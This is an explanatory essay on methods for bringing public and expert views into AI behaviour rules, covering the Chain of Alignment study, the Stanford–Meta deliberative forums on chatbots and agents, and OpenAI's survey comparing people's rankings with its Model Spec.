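The moral graph also involves hidden factual claims, which are in the stories that GPT-4 writes. In the story about discipline and curiosity, the fictional person comes to believe that curiosity can drive growth and achievement more powerfully than discipline alone. Whether this is true of ten-year-olds who won't do their homework is a question for psychologists. A participant who said that the person had become wiser may have been endorsing a value, believing a claim about children, or both. Klingefjord and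 colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's biases can affect the stories and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest using real accounts of how people's values changed, which would be more authentic but could also contain factual mistakes. It would also help to give some participants a story in which the person's values change in the opposite direction, to see whether they find that change equally wise.

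They also concede that the best values for a person and for an AI system may differ, for example in therapy. The chatbot asks participants to draw on their own lives, but a friend advising a girl about an abortion knows her and can call her the next day. Participants have to allow for this difference, which again requires some knowledge of what the AI can do.

Principles are no better a starting point, because a person who votes on "The AI should give good legal advice" has the same gaps in knowledge and no example that might reveal them. The University of Washington team wants cases to supplement AI constitutions, not replace them, and asks on its project page whether concrete examples help people agree or make them lose sight of the bigger picture. *PolicyCraft (2024)* offers some evidence that they help. People who used a tool that prompted them to discuss concrete cases wrote policies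 with more support and consensus among those affected than people who used a version without that help. Caputo proposes a similar combination for AI constitutions, in which participants on a platform like Polis would see model-written examples of each principle and discuss how it should apply to them. Someone with the relevant expertise would still have to check the examples for accuracy.

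## Chain of Alignment: the public sets goals and experts write the rules

When people vote on a principle or rate a finished answer, their judgment depends partly on what they expect the result to be. In *Chain of Alignment*, a short workshop paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) tried to leave that prediction to people better able to make it. They asked ordinary Americans only what a chatbot's answers about mental health should achieve, and asked mental-health experts which rules would achieve it. A language model then scored answers against the rules. In Konya's 2023 collective-dialogue project, the public had voted on the policy clauses themselves.

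### Separating wishes from predictions

The paper gives the example of Alice, who rates a chatbot's answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers whichever answers she thinks make survival likelier. If she knows little about medicine, she may favour an answer that does harm. She may also disagree with a neighbour who wants exactly the same thing but has different medical beliefs. Konya and colleagues call this mixing of wishes and predictions "normative-empirical conflation". In their notation, person *h*'s support for an action *a*, such as a model's answer, is roughly

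φ(*h*, *a*) ≈ Σⱼ φ(*h*, *j*) × Δpₕ(*j* | *a*)

Here φ(*h*, *j*) is how much person *h* wants objective *j*, and Δpₕ(*j* | *a*) is how much they believe action *a* changes the chance of achieving it. Suppose Alice and her neighbour both give survival a weight of 1, but she thinks an answer raises the chance by 10 percentage points and he thinks it lowers it by 10. Their verdicts are +0.1 and −0.1, so they would vote differently. If experts estimate the effect at +5 points, both verdicts become +0.05. The method takes only the first factor from the public and the second from the best available source, which for now is experts.

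Konya and colleagues see a related problem in AI constitutions. A principle such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" leaves the meaning of "good" up to the model. A precise rule avoids this, but people who vote on one are again guessing at its effects. Chain of Alignment therefore uses both objectives and rules. Objectives state which outcomes answers should bring about or avoid, and which values, such as compassion, they should respect in the process. Rules describe behaviour that anyone can observe in an answer.

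### How the public chose the objectives

The researchers divided mental-health conversations into three domains: general information, non-urgent problems, and high-risk cases, in which someone is in danger or can barely function. For each domain, they recruited about 600 Americans for two online dialogues, with about 300 in each.

In the first dialogue, participants read about the domain and saw examples of chatbot conversations. They considered their own experiences and what makes such cases difficult, then wrote more than 1,000 statements describing good outcomes, bad outcomes and values. About ten people voted on each statement, and a statistical model predicted the missing votes. GPT-4 condensed the statements with estimated agreement of at least about 50 per cent in every demographic group into a draft, which about seven mental-health experts then revised in a workshop of one to two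 hours.

In the second dialogue, new participants voted on the revised objectives and ranked them. An objective was kept if more than 75 per cent of all participants and more than 66 per cent of every demographic group supported it, thresholds that Konya and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Each objective's ranking score was the average across participants, with 1 point for first place, 0 for last and evenly spaced points in between. Each domain ended up with five to seven each of good outcomes, bad outcomes and values.

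Between 96 and 98 per cent of participants supported the full list for their domain, with a margin of error of 2 points. Support in the least favourable group was between 92 and 96 per cent. The sample again leaned towards AI enthusiasts, and only 19 per cent of participants were more concerned than excited about AI. This time the imbalance could hardly have inflated the result, because participants were also grouped by their attitude to AI and support was above 90 per cent in every group. However, people with very little schooling made up only 1 per cent of the sample, compared with 10 per cent of American adults.

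### From an objective to a scored answer

Seven experts helped write the rules. GPT-4 drafted some from the experts' explanations of why example answers did or did not serve the objectives, and the experts proposed others after rating answers themselves. After merging, each domain had between 9 and 27 rules. Several experts then judged whether following each rule would raise, lower or not affect the chance of achieving each objective. A rule's alignment with an objective is the share of experts who chose "raise" minus the share who chose "lower", and its weight is its average alignment across all objectives in the domain. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

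One high-risk objective is "The user avoids impulsive actions". The experts thought the rule "Avoid offering unsolicited advice on personal decisions" served it well. The rule gives "You should just break up with your partner" as an example of what not to say. The figures and the conversation that follow are invented. If five of seven experts thought the rule would help with the objective, one thought it would hurt and one saw no effect, the rule's alignment with the objective would be (5 − 1)/7, or 0.57. Averaging in the other objectives might bring the rule's weight to 0.4.

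A user writes that she has not slept for three nights since a fight with her partner and can't get to work. The chatbot replies that it is sorry to hear this, that she should leave him tonight, and that relaxation exercises help with sleep. GPT-4o grades the reply on three of the domain's rules, in five steps from −1 (breaks the rule) to 1 (follows it):

| Rule | Weight | Grade | Weight × grade |
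|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the user's distress immediately | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions | 0.4 | −1 | −0.40 |
| Give enough detail to act on a recommendation | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |

The score is the sum of the last column divided by the sum of the weights, −0.05/1.2, or about −0.04. Without the sentence about leaving, the second grade would be 1 and the score would be about 0.63. A developer could use these scores to train a model, block bad answers or test a model before release.

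### How well the score matched the experts

To test the score, mental-health experts rated 65 answers directly against the objectives. The correlation between their average ratings and the automatic scores was 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Given one answer that the experts had rated positively and one that they had rated negatively, the score would rank the positively rated one higher about 96 per cent of the time (an AUC of 0.964).

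This is a good result for a simple formula, although 65 answers is a small sample for three domains. It shows that the score can reproduce the experts' judgement, but not that users would be better off. Konya and colleagues did not train a model on the score, so they could not see how a model trained to maximise it would behave.

The test also provides little evidence about the link between objectives and rules. When the researchers gave every rule the same weight, the correlation fell only from 0.842 to 0.833, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps any sensible rules for talking about mental health would have done about as well. Comparing these rules with ones experts wrote without seeing the public's objectives would have shown what the objectives added.

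The public's ranking of the objectives has no effect on the score. The formula counts all the objectives equally because nearly everyone supported every one, so ranking avoiding impulsive actions first and feeling validated last would have produced the same score as the reverse. When two objectives conflict, the experts' judgements determine the balance between them.

The experts also recorded only whether a rule helps, not how much. With 15 to 21 objectives in a domain, a rule that every expert considered vital for one objective and irrelevant to the others would have a weight of at most 0.07, about half the lowest weight in the study. A rule about directing suicidal users to a crisis line might be an example. Following most of the rules can also make up for a disastrous violation of one. An answer that follows nine equally weighted rules and breaks the tenth scores 0.8, even if the tenth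 forbids describing a suicide method. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores interactions between rules and suggest learning these from a larger set of expert ratings.

### Why almost everyone agreed

Konya and colleagues contrast their 96 per cent support with the roughly three-quarters who supported a policy from the earlier process. They suspect that support rose because people no longer had to agree on what a policy would do. This is plausible, since people seem able to want an objective, such as avoiding impulsive actions, without knowing how a chatbot could help.

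But the objectives may also be so general that nobody has a reason to reject them. It is hard to imagine anyone opposing "The user develops a better understanding of the issue or diagnosis". People can also agree on an objective while holding opposed beliefs about what it involves. If the objective is that the user "takes appropriate positive action", one participant might think of calling a crisis line and another of talking to a priest. The process favours general wording because it drops any objective that one demographic group dislikes.

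The study cannot separate these explanations, because the public never voted on the rules and never had to give up one objective for another. The ranking comes closest to such a choice, but the paper does not report how the ranking came out. A better test would ask people to choose, for example, between a user's control over who learns of a crisis and quick help from someone nearby.

### Experts' values and experts' blind spots

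The rule against unsolicited advice is based partly on a prediction about impulsive behaviour and partly on a professional norm of leaving decisions to the client. The public had no vote on the rule, and someone who has escaped a violent partner may think a chatbot should sometimes tell a user to leave.

Before assessing a rule against the objectives, the experts in the study said whether they personally supported it. The rules they liked more were, if anything, slightly worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones (an average correlation of −0.17), while rules they judged to serve the objectives better were slightly better at it (0.23). Asking experts about objectives may therefore filter out some of their personal taste, but these correlations are weak, and the second was practically zero in the high-risk domain. The correlations also can't reveal a value that all the experts share,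 because experts decided which answers counted as good.

Experts often disagree about what makes a good answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model answers using the same instructions. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually considered the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different clinical philosophies, which emphasised safety, keeping the person engaged, or cultural background, rather than from carelessness. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether an answer was desirable, compared with the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses.

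The Chain of Alignment test used averages, so individual experts may have disagreed considerably despite the high correlation. Agreed objectives might reduce such disagreement, since Jafari and colleagues asked for ratings of general safety and quality instead. But some disputes are about what the AI is for. In *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), small groups of mental-health experts were asked to write rules for a model, and some disagreed about whether it should act like a therapist at all. Clinical training helps experts predict the effects of such a role, but it gives them no special authority to decide whether people should have artificial therapists.

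Mental-health experts may also know little about AI models. In early 2024, Feng and colleagues observed 19 workshops in which nine clinicians wrote rules with OpenAI. The clinicians had no model that followed their rules, and one remarked that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The researchers then built a tool that let experts try a draft rule on a model immediately, and experts who used it changed their rules in response to what they saw. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) raises the same problem with public exercises, whose participants usually can't check whether the model does what they intended. Chain of Alignment also has this problem, because the people who approved the objectives saw neither the rules nor the scored answers.

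Konya and colleagues hope that more capable AI systems can eventually supplement or replace the experts. They tested several models on judging whether rules serve objectives, and GPT-4 matched the experts about as well as one expert matched another, though less well than a group of experts did. Newer models would probably come closer. However, a test of similarity to experts can't show that a model predicts better than they do, and a model that imitates experts may also pick up their values.

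### When the means change the goal

In the equation, a person's desire for an objective stays the same whatever it takes to achieve it. But people often change their minds about a goal when they learn what it requires. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and says that detecting a useful share of such rare cases means accepting some false alarms. A participant who wanted users in danger to get help quickly might want it less after learning that novelists and grieving relatives would also receive crisis messages. Experts can estimate how often this would happen, but they can't work out from a list of objectives how many false alarms the public would accept.

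The study partly accounted for this. Participants discussed trade-offs before proposing objectives, and the values on the final list limit how a chatbot may pursue the outcomes. In the second dialogue, they also voted on the whole list twice, before and after going through its items. A change between those votes could show the effect of thinking about the list, but not of learning its drawbacks in practice. Measuring that second effect would require a third vote, after participants had seen the experts' rules, some typical answers and the expected errors. Participants would need another briefing, but only on the consequences of existing rules.

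OpenAI has since used experts on a much larger scale. In 2025, more than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated ChatGPT's replies or advised on its approach to mental health. The process OpenAI describes includes user research and expert review, but no public vote on what the answers should achieve.

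## The deliberative polls on AI run by Stanford with Meta and other companies

Chain of Alignment left predictions about a rule's effects to experts. A deliberative poll is meant to teach members of the public enough to make such predictions themselves. Since 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several of these polls on AI, first with Meta and later with a group of companies. Meta calls its own polls Community Forums. In the first one on AI, the organizers tested participants' knowledge before and after, and compared their opinions with those of a control group.

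### How the 2023 forum worked

In October 2023, 1,545 people from four countries chosen by Meta (Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States) discussed what principles should guide how AI chatbots treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as four separate polls, because each country had its own sample and held its discussions in its own language.

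The polling company YouGov first surveyed 16,344 members of its online panels, and about a third said they would like to take part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, whose members were asked to answer both surveys without a briefing or discussion. Only 39 per cent of those invited attended, while 74 per cent of the control group completed the second survey.

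The briefing materials gave background information on 38 proposals and arguments for and against them. Stanford directed the design, working with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research consultancy. An advisory committee checked the materials and provided many of the experts. Chang and colleagues do not name the people who drafted the briefing.

The forum took place over the weekend of 28 and 29 October (Chang and colleagues don't give the number of hours). Participants alternated between small video groups and larger sessions with experts. Software moderated the small groups by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk, stepping in when someone was rude and moving the group on to the next proposal. It also helped each group agree on questions, which the experts then answered, whereas voters in Anthropic's exercise had no chance to question experts.

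Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and say that the weighted results generalise to each country's population. YouGov's weights corrected for characteristics such as age, gender and education, but not for interest in the subject. Fewer than one in ten of the people first surveyed attended the forum. Before it began, 59.5 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, slightly more than the share of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT in Pew's survey that March. Chatbot use was growing quickly, but the forum probably still attracted people who knew more about AI than the general public did.

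### What participants learned

Both surveys included five multiple-choice questions about chatbots and the large language models behind them. The briefing materials contained all the answers. The table shows the percentage of participants who answered each question correctly before and after the forum. The last row gives the average number of correct answers, calculated by adding up the percentages.

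| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is one way of using AI chatbots? | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| What are some challenges of using them? | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How do they work? | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
| What does it mean when they have hallucinations? | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What kind of data do large language models train on? | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |
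| Average correct answers out of five | 1.5 → 1.7 | 1.8 → 2.4 | 1.8 → 2.2 | 2.0 → 2.5 |

In every country, participants learned most about hallucinations, false statements that a chatbot presents as fact. This knowledge is useful for judging rules about medical advice or citing sources. But even the Americans, who did best, got only half of the questions right on average after the forum. About three-quarters of them couldn't say what kind of data a language model trains on.

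On questions with one correct answer, scores rose most where "Don't know" answers fell. Chang and colleagues infer that participants were mostly acquiring new knowledge, not replacing false beliefs. If so, the briefing worked better for people who knew they lacked an answer than for people who believed a wrong one. Chang and colleagues report no quiz scores for the control group, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the questions twice.

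The quiz covered what chatbots do and, to some extent, how developers build them, but not how a written rule changes a model or what it does at scale.

### Which opinions changed

Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The percentages in favour before and after the forum were as follows:

| Proposal, shortened | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
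| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Use the user's emotional cues to offer support, if the user is informed | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
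| Stop entertainment chatbots from answering questions outside their role | 42 → 48 | 41 → 49 | 41 → 56 | 43 → 58 |
| Let informed users do as they like, including romantic relationships | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |
| Train chatbots to offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Let an assistant give answers that some people find offensive | 45 → 37 | 33 → 33 | 38 → 41 | 42 → 38 |
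| Use the user's online activity, with permission, to personalise answers | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |

The most consistent change was a drop in support for using past conversations without telling the user. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support fell by about 30 percentage points, although that group had only about 50 people.

Participants also changed their minds about how often a chatbot should say that it is a bot. Before the forum, 34 per cent of American participants and 22 per cent of Spanish participants wanted a reminder with every answer. Afterwards, 19 and 6 per cent did, and more preferred occasional reminders or a notice when the user signs up. Perhaps the discussion made them think about how tiresome constant reminders would be.

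Some of the increases in support came from people who had started without a clear opinion. German support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose by 11.5 points, but opposition stayed at about 50 per cent. The share answering "don't know" fell from 13 to 5 per cent, and fewer people chose the middle of the scale. The share of Americans with no opinion on whether entertainment chatbots should stay within their role fell from 24 per cent before the forum to 13 per cent after it.

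To estimate how much the forum itself contributed, Chang and colleagues subtracted the control group's change from the participants' change:

effect = (*P*₂ − *P*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

Here *P* and *C* are the average ratings of the participants and the control group, and 1 and 2 stand for the first and second surveys. American participants' support for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points, from 5.11 to 4.15 (the ratings are rounded). Support in the control group, which did not attend the deliberations, fell by 0.37 points, from 5.14 to 4.77, more than a third of the participants' drop. The estimated effect is therefore −0.60. In Brazil, support fell by 1.06 points among participants and rose by 0.09 in the control group, for an effect of −1.15, the largest in the study.

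Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 proposals in each of the four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. They found 30 statistically significant effects, while chance alone would produce about seven. Eleven were in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Opinion on the first two proposals in the table shifted in three of the four countries, more than for any other proposal.

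Support for chatbots that draw on the perspectives of international organisations, even when these conflict with local ones, fell from 70 to 62 per cent in Brazil and rose from 47 to 55 per cent in Spain. This suggests that, at least on this question, the briefing did not simply push everyone towards the same answer.

### Which opinions stayed the same

In most of the 144 comparisons, the forum had no detectable effect. Opinions on whether chatbots should rely mainly on globally recognised sources, such as the World Health Organization, moved by no more than five points in any country. Support for letting people use a chatbot's help in a relationship only if the other person knows also hardly changed. It was between 51 and 65 per cent before the forum and between 52 and 62 per cent afterwards.

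Chang and colleagues argue that these results matter too, because participants kept their opinions after hearing the counterarguments. That is fair, since a briefing that changed every opinion would be suspicious. But the average opinion can also stay the same because people paid little attention to a proposal, or because equal numbers moved in each direction.

Some of the final opinions were also hard to reconcile. After the forum, 64 per cent of Brazilians agreed that users should be allowed to interact with chatbots in any lawful way, whether or not they are informed. Only 38 per cent agreed that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, "including romantic relationships". The first proposal gives users at least as much freedom, but it got more support in all four countries. Since 78 per cent of Brazilians also wanted chatbots trained to avoid romance, at least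 four in ten must have supported both that limit and the first proposal. A company would find it hard to satisfy them. A weekend of discussion evidently did not lead people to compare all their answers, and mentioning romance seems to have greatly reduced support.

### Users and non-users

Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used a chatbot with people who had not. The two groups held broadly similar views, and their views usually shifted in the same direction, but non-users were more cautious. The gaps were widest in the United States. Before the forum, support for humanlike chatbots was about 20 points higher among American users than among non-users, and support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher.

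The gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from unequal familiarity with AI. But in Brazil, the largest gap appeared only after the forum, when non-users withdrew support for letting chatbots give potentially offensive answers to informed users. The gap on offensive answers also widened slightly in Spain. Non-users may have been reacting to arguments that were new to them, or they may like offensive chatbots less.

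The forum led some non-users to try a chatbot. The share of participants who had tried one rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country, so roughly a fifth to a third of the former non-users had tried one by the second survey. Chang and colleagues do not specify whether they kept these people in the non-user group when they compared opinions afterwards. If they moved them out, the people who remained in that group may have been less curious about AI from the start.

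The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose in all four countries, by 4 to 5 points in Brazil, Germany and the United States and by 9 points in Spain. But agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States.

### What the comparison can show

A before-and-after survey alone shows only that people changed their answers. They may have read the news in the meantime, thought about the first survey or become used to the questions. A control group accounts for these influences if it resembles the participants. The match was fairly close in three countries: before the forum, the two groups differed significantly on only three proposals in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the United States. In Germany they differed on 13 of 36. The German participants started out more cautious than the control group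 on most of these, including romantic relationships with chatbots, which they rated 3.77, compared with the control group's 4.83.

This difference makes some of the German effects hard to interpret. For example, Chang and colleagues report a significant positive effect of 0.45 points on support for letting people use AI in their relationships without the other person's knowledge. But support among the German participants fell slightly, from 3.16 to 3.04. The effect is positive only because support in the control group fell further, from 3.88 to 3.31, which brought it closer to the participants' level. About half of the largest German effect, an increase in support for information from national organisations, also came from a fall in the control group.

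Even with a perfectly matched control group, the surveys could only measure the effect of the forum as a whole. Participants read the briefing, watched videos, talked with strangers and listened to experts, and some tried a chatbot for the first time. The survey results would look the same whether a participant turned against the secret use of past conversations because the briefing explained how chatbots use personal data, because someone in the group described a bad experience, or because everyone else opposed it and disagreeing was awkward.

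Separating the effects of the briefing and the discussion would require at least one more group, which would read the briefing and answer the second survey without any discussion. If its members' opinions changed as much as those of the full participants, the discussion added little. Another group could discuss the proposals without a briefing. It would be easier to check whether the people who learned most also changed their opinions most. Chang and colleagues left the reasons for the changes to later reports.

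### The 2024 forum on AI agents

In October 2024, Meta and Stanford held another forum about AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. It involved 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and had a control group of about 1,000. After reading background material and lists of benefits and drawbacks, participants discussed 19 proposals in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. As in 2023, small groups sent questions to experts.

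*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the Deliberative Democracy Lab, reports that participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers about them, rather than have memory on by default or be asked only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing something and to report completed tasks to users. They also preferred that users learn about AI before using it, which may partly reflect their own experience at the forum. The lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that they favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues, and preferred agents adapted to their culture or region over standardised ones.

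Large majorities of participants had already used AI, and the share rose again during the forum. In Turkey, it rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. Participants understood some facts about AI better afterwards, but still had difficulty with technical topics such as hallucinations, on which the 2023 participants had improved most. The two forums took place in different countries, so this difference doesn't mean that the second briefing was worse.

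Agreement that more proactive agents are intrusive fell during the forum. Agreement that AI will make people feel less lonely also fell, though in 2023 it had risen or stayed level in every country. Whether AI relieves loneliness is a factual question that nobody could answer with much confidence at the time. The difference from 2023 may be due to the countries, the briefing, the experts or the move from chatbots to agents.

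### The forum with several companies

In November 2025, Stanford ran a forum on AI agents for Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal, with 503 participants from the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the Collective Intelligence Project, the American non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions among the reviewers who checked the participants' briefing for balance and accuracy. Some of these reviewers then answered participants' questions as experts.

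Participants supported agents for repetitive and low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking users about their norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that people preferred this to having an agent guess their norms from their location or language.

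Whether approval makes a risky task safe depends on facts as well as values. A user who approves a bank transfer can check the amount and the recipient, but someone who approves an agent's choice of medicine may have no way of noticing a mistake. The published findings do not show whether participants considered this difference. Stanford's announcement describes the opinions participants reached but gives no quiz scores or figures for how far opinions moved. It does say that the discussions showed a need for better public understanding of what agents can do.

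Meta and Stanford held a separate forum that month on AI wearables, such as smart glasses. Meta lists 550 participants from the same two countries. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published the American results in June. They include views on how people should use such devices ten years from now, a question on which a briefing can offer only forecasts. Stanford has also announced a 2026 forum on AI agents, involving more companies.

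### What the companies say they changed

Meta's governance director said the company published the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). Meta later promised to disclose more about how it acts on the forums. Stanford planned calls with participants from all the forums since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded. Meta also agreed to support independent researchers who would evaluate the data.

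These are improvements to the forums, not changes to chatbots or agents. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, presents the findings as support for personalised AI with suitable controls, but does not name a product or rule that changed because of them. Meta's page on the forum with several companies does not name one either. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that forum underscored the importance of Cohere's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards.

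Kris Rose, who worked on the forums at Meta, acknowledges that companies and governments could easily keep many early exercises in public input separate from their main decisions. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), he argues that growing public anxiety about AI has since made such input harder to ignore. He wants the public to set values and priorities, while experts work out the technical details. Participants in the forums did more than set values and priorities, because many of the proposals they considered were specific enough for a company to follow or reject. A company can easily agree that users should be informed. It would be harder to act on the 2023 result, in which majorities in all four countries supported training chatbots to avoid romance, because the company would have to refuse something that more than a third of participants wanted to allow.

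## OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec: ranking answers instead of reading rules

In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people on how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. OpenAI had funded the democratic-inputs grants in 2023, and by February 2025 it was running pilot studies in which a similar number of people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. In the new survey, participants ranked finished answers, and OpenAI inferred from the rankings which rules they would want. This asked much less of them than Meta's forums had asked of their participants. They didn't have to study a briefing or vote on a proposal, and they never read the Model Spec.

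### What participants did

According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants lived in 19 countries. About a third were in the United States and the rest in countries such as Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan. Everyone had to be able to read English but could write in their native language. OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria biased the selection.

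Each participant worked through between 5 and 20 prompts in the same way:

1. They read a request from an imaginary user, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and four possible answers from a chatbot.
2. They ranked the four answers and explained their ranking.
3. They rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add criteria of their own.

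The prompts came from parts of the Model Spec on which reasonable people may differ, including fairness, expressing uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. To get four distinct answers, OpenAI had a model describe several opinions about the ideal answer and then write answers to match them. Participants who wanted none of the four could say so only in the explanation or the added criteria.

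### Comparing the rankings with the Model Spec

OpenAI then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers) instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Model Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time on average. This figure probably counts pairs of answers. If so, a typical participant agreed with the ranker on about five of the six possible pairs, compared with three expected by chance.

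Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Even if participants agree with the ranker on 80 per cent of pairs on average, they could still often disagree with each other. If two people each agree with the ranker on 80 per cent of pairs, and their disagreements with it are independent, they agree with each other on 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²).

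It's also unclear how much of the agreement is due to the Model Spec. OpenAI notes that the document leaves a lot open to interpretation, so a different ranker might read it differently. The model behind the ranker had also trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced its reading. It may have put popular answers first partly because it had learned what people like. Running the same model without the Model Spec would show how much the text contributed. If agreement stayed close to 80 per cent, the text contributed little.

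### From disagreements to proposed rules

The researchers concentrated on the largest gaps between participants and the ranker, and tried two ways of turning them into changes to the text.

In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations and proposed new wording. The Model Spec Ranker then ranked the answers again under the new wording, and the system kept proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. The researchers gave the model both large batches of conversations, which could reveal broad patterns, and single conversations, which let it think about subtler problems. The two approaches produced substantially overlapping proposals.

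In the other version, a researcher read the participants' responses as a whole and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then checked whether participants' explanations supported each proposal, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. This version caught things that the automated one missed. For example, the researcher inferred from one conversation that participants would want the model to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a person cannot read the explanations of hundreds of thousands of participants, so OpenAI doubts that this version will work for much larger surveys.

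Both versions require inferring a general rule from particular answers. Someone who ranks a blunt answer about a conspiracy theory last may want the chatbot to be politer, to give more evidence or to leave the subject alone. These reasons would lead to different rules but produce the same ranking. The written explanations help, but OpenAI concedes that the only sure way to find out is to ask people about the proposed change and its effects on the model, which it did not do.

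### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and treated clarifications of what it already intended differently from changes of principle, which would alter that intention. It also warned that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with high authority, which users and developers cannot override.

One change OpenAI adopted concerns political persuasion. In February, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a particular politician, unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. By 27 October, the *Model Spec* (2025) allowed political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, with the same exception. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, gives the same before-and-after wording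 and lists the change as a result of the survey.

The change is small, since both editions list a speech in favour of Candidate X as a request the model should help with. The new wording makes it clearer that the audience matters rather than the subject, which may stop a model from refusing too much, but it doesn't permit users to do anything new.

Participants also wanted two larger changes. Many favoured more political content tailored to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI and a summary by LLMBase, OpenAI refused the first because of the risk of large-scale individual political targeting, and deferred the second until it had done more research and product work. The February edition gave the restrictions on both kinds of content the highest level of authority, and OpenAI had said that public input would count least at that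 level.

### Risks that no single conversation shows

OpenAI's explanation of the review is the most important part of the study for the problem of missing facts. The reviewers weighed participants' preferences against risks not directly visible in the data. They considered whether a more permissive rule could enable mass manipulation, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended.

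An example from the Model Spec illustrates the difficulty. A 41-year-old father of two daughters says he is thinking of voting for Candidate X and asks the model to change his mind. An answer that appeals to his children and his interest in AI looks like the most helpful one, since he is an adult and asked to be persuaded. OpenAI nevertheless wants the model to give him relevant information and general arguments without tailoring the persuasion to him, because if tailoring were allowed, anyone could get it by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

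A participant who ranks answers to this request sees only one man and his question. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a campaign sends the same kind of request a million times, each with a different voter's details, and that the tailored replies change one more vote in 500 than general arguments would. The extra 2,000 votes could decide a close election. Each conversation would still look like the father's, so the participant could be right about the best answer for him and still favour a rule with bad effects.

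Ranking answers requires no knowledge of training, but it may make scale harder to think about, because a single vivid case draws attention away from what happens when millions of people use the same system. Someone who reads the principle "the AI should help people to write personal political messages" may be more likely to wonder who else would use that help. The Case Law project had partly addressed this problem by asking raters how likely an answer was to harm other people who ask the same question.

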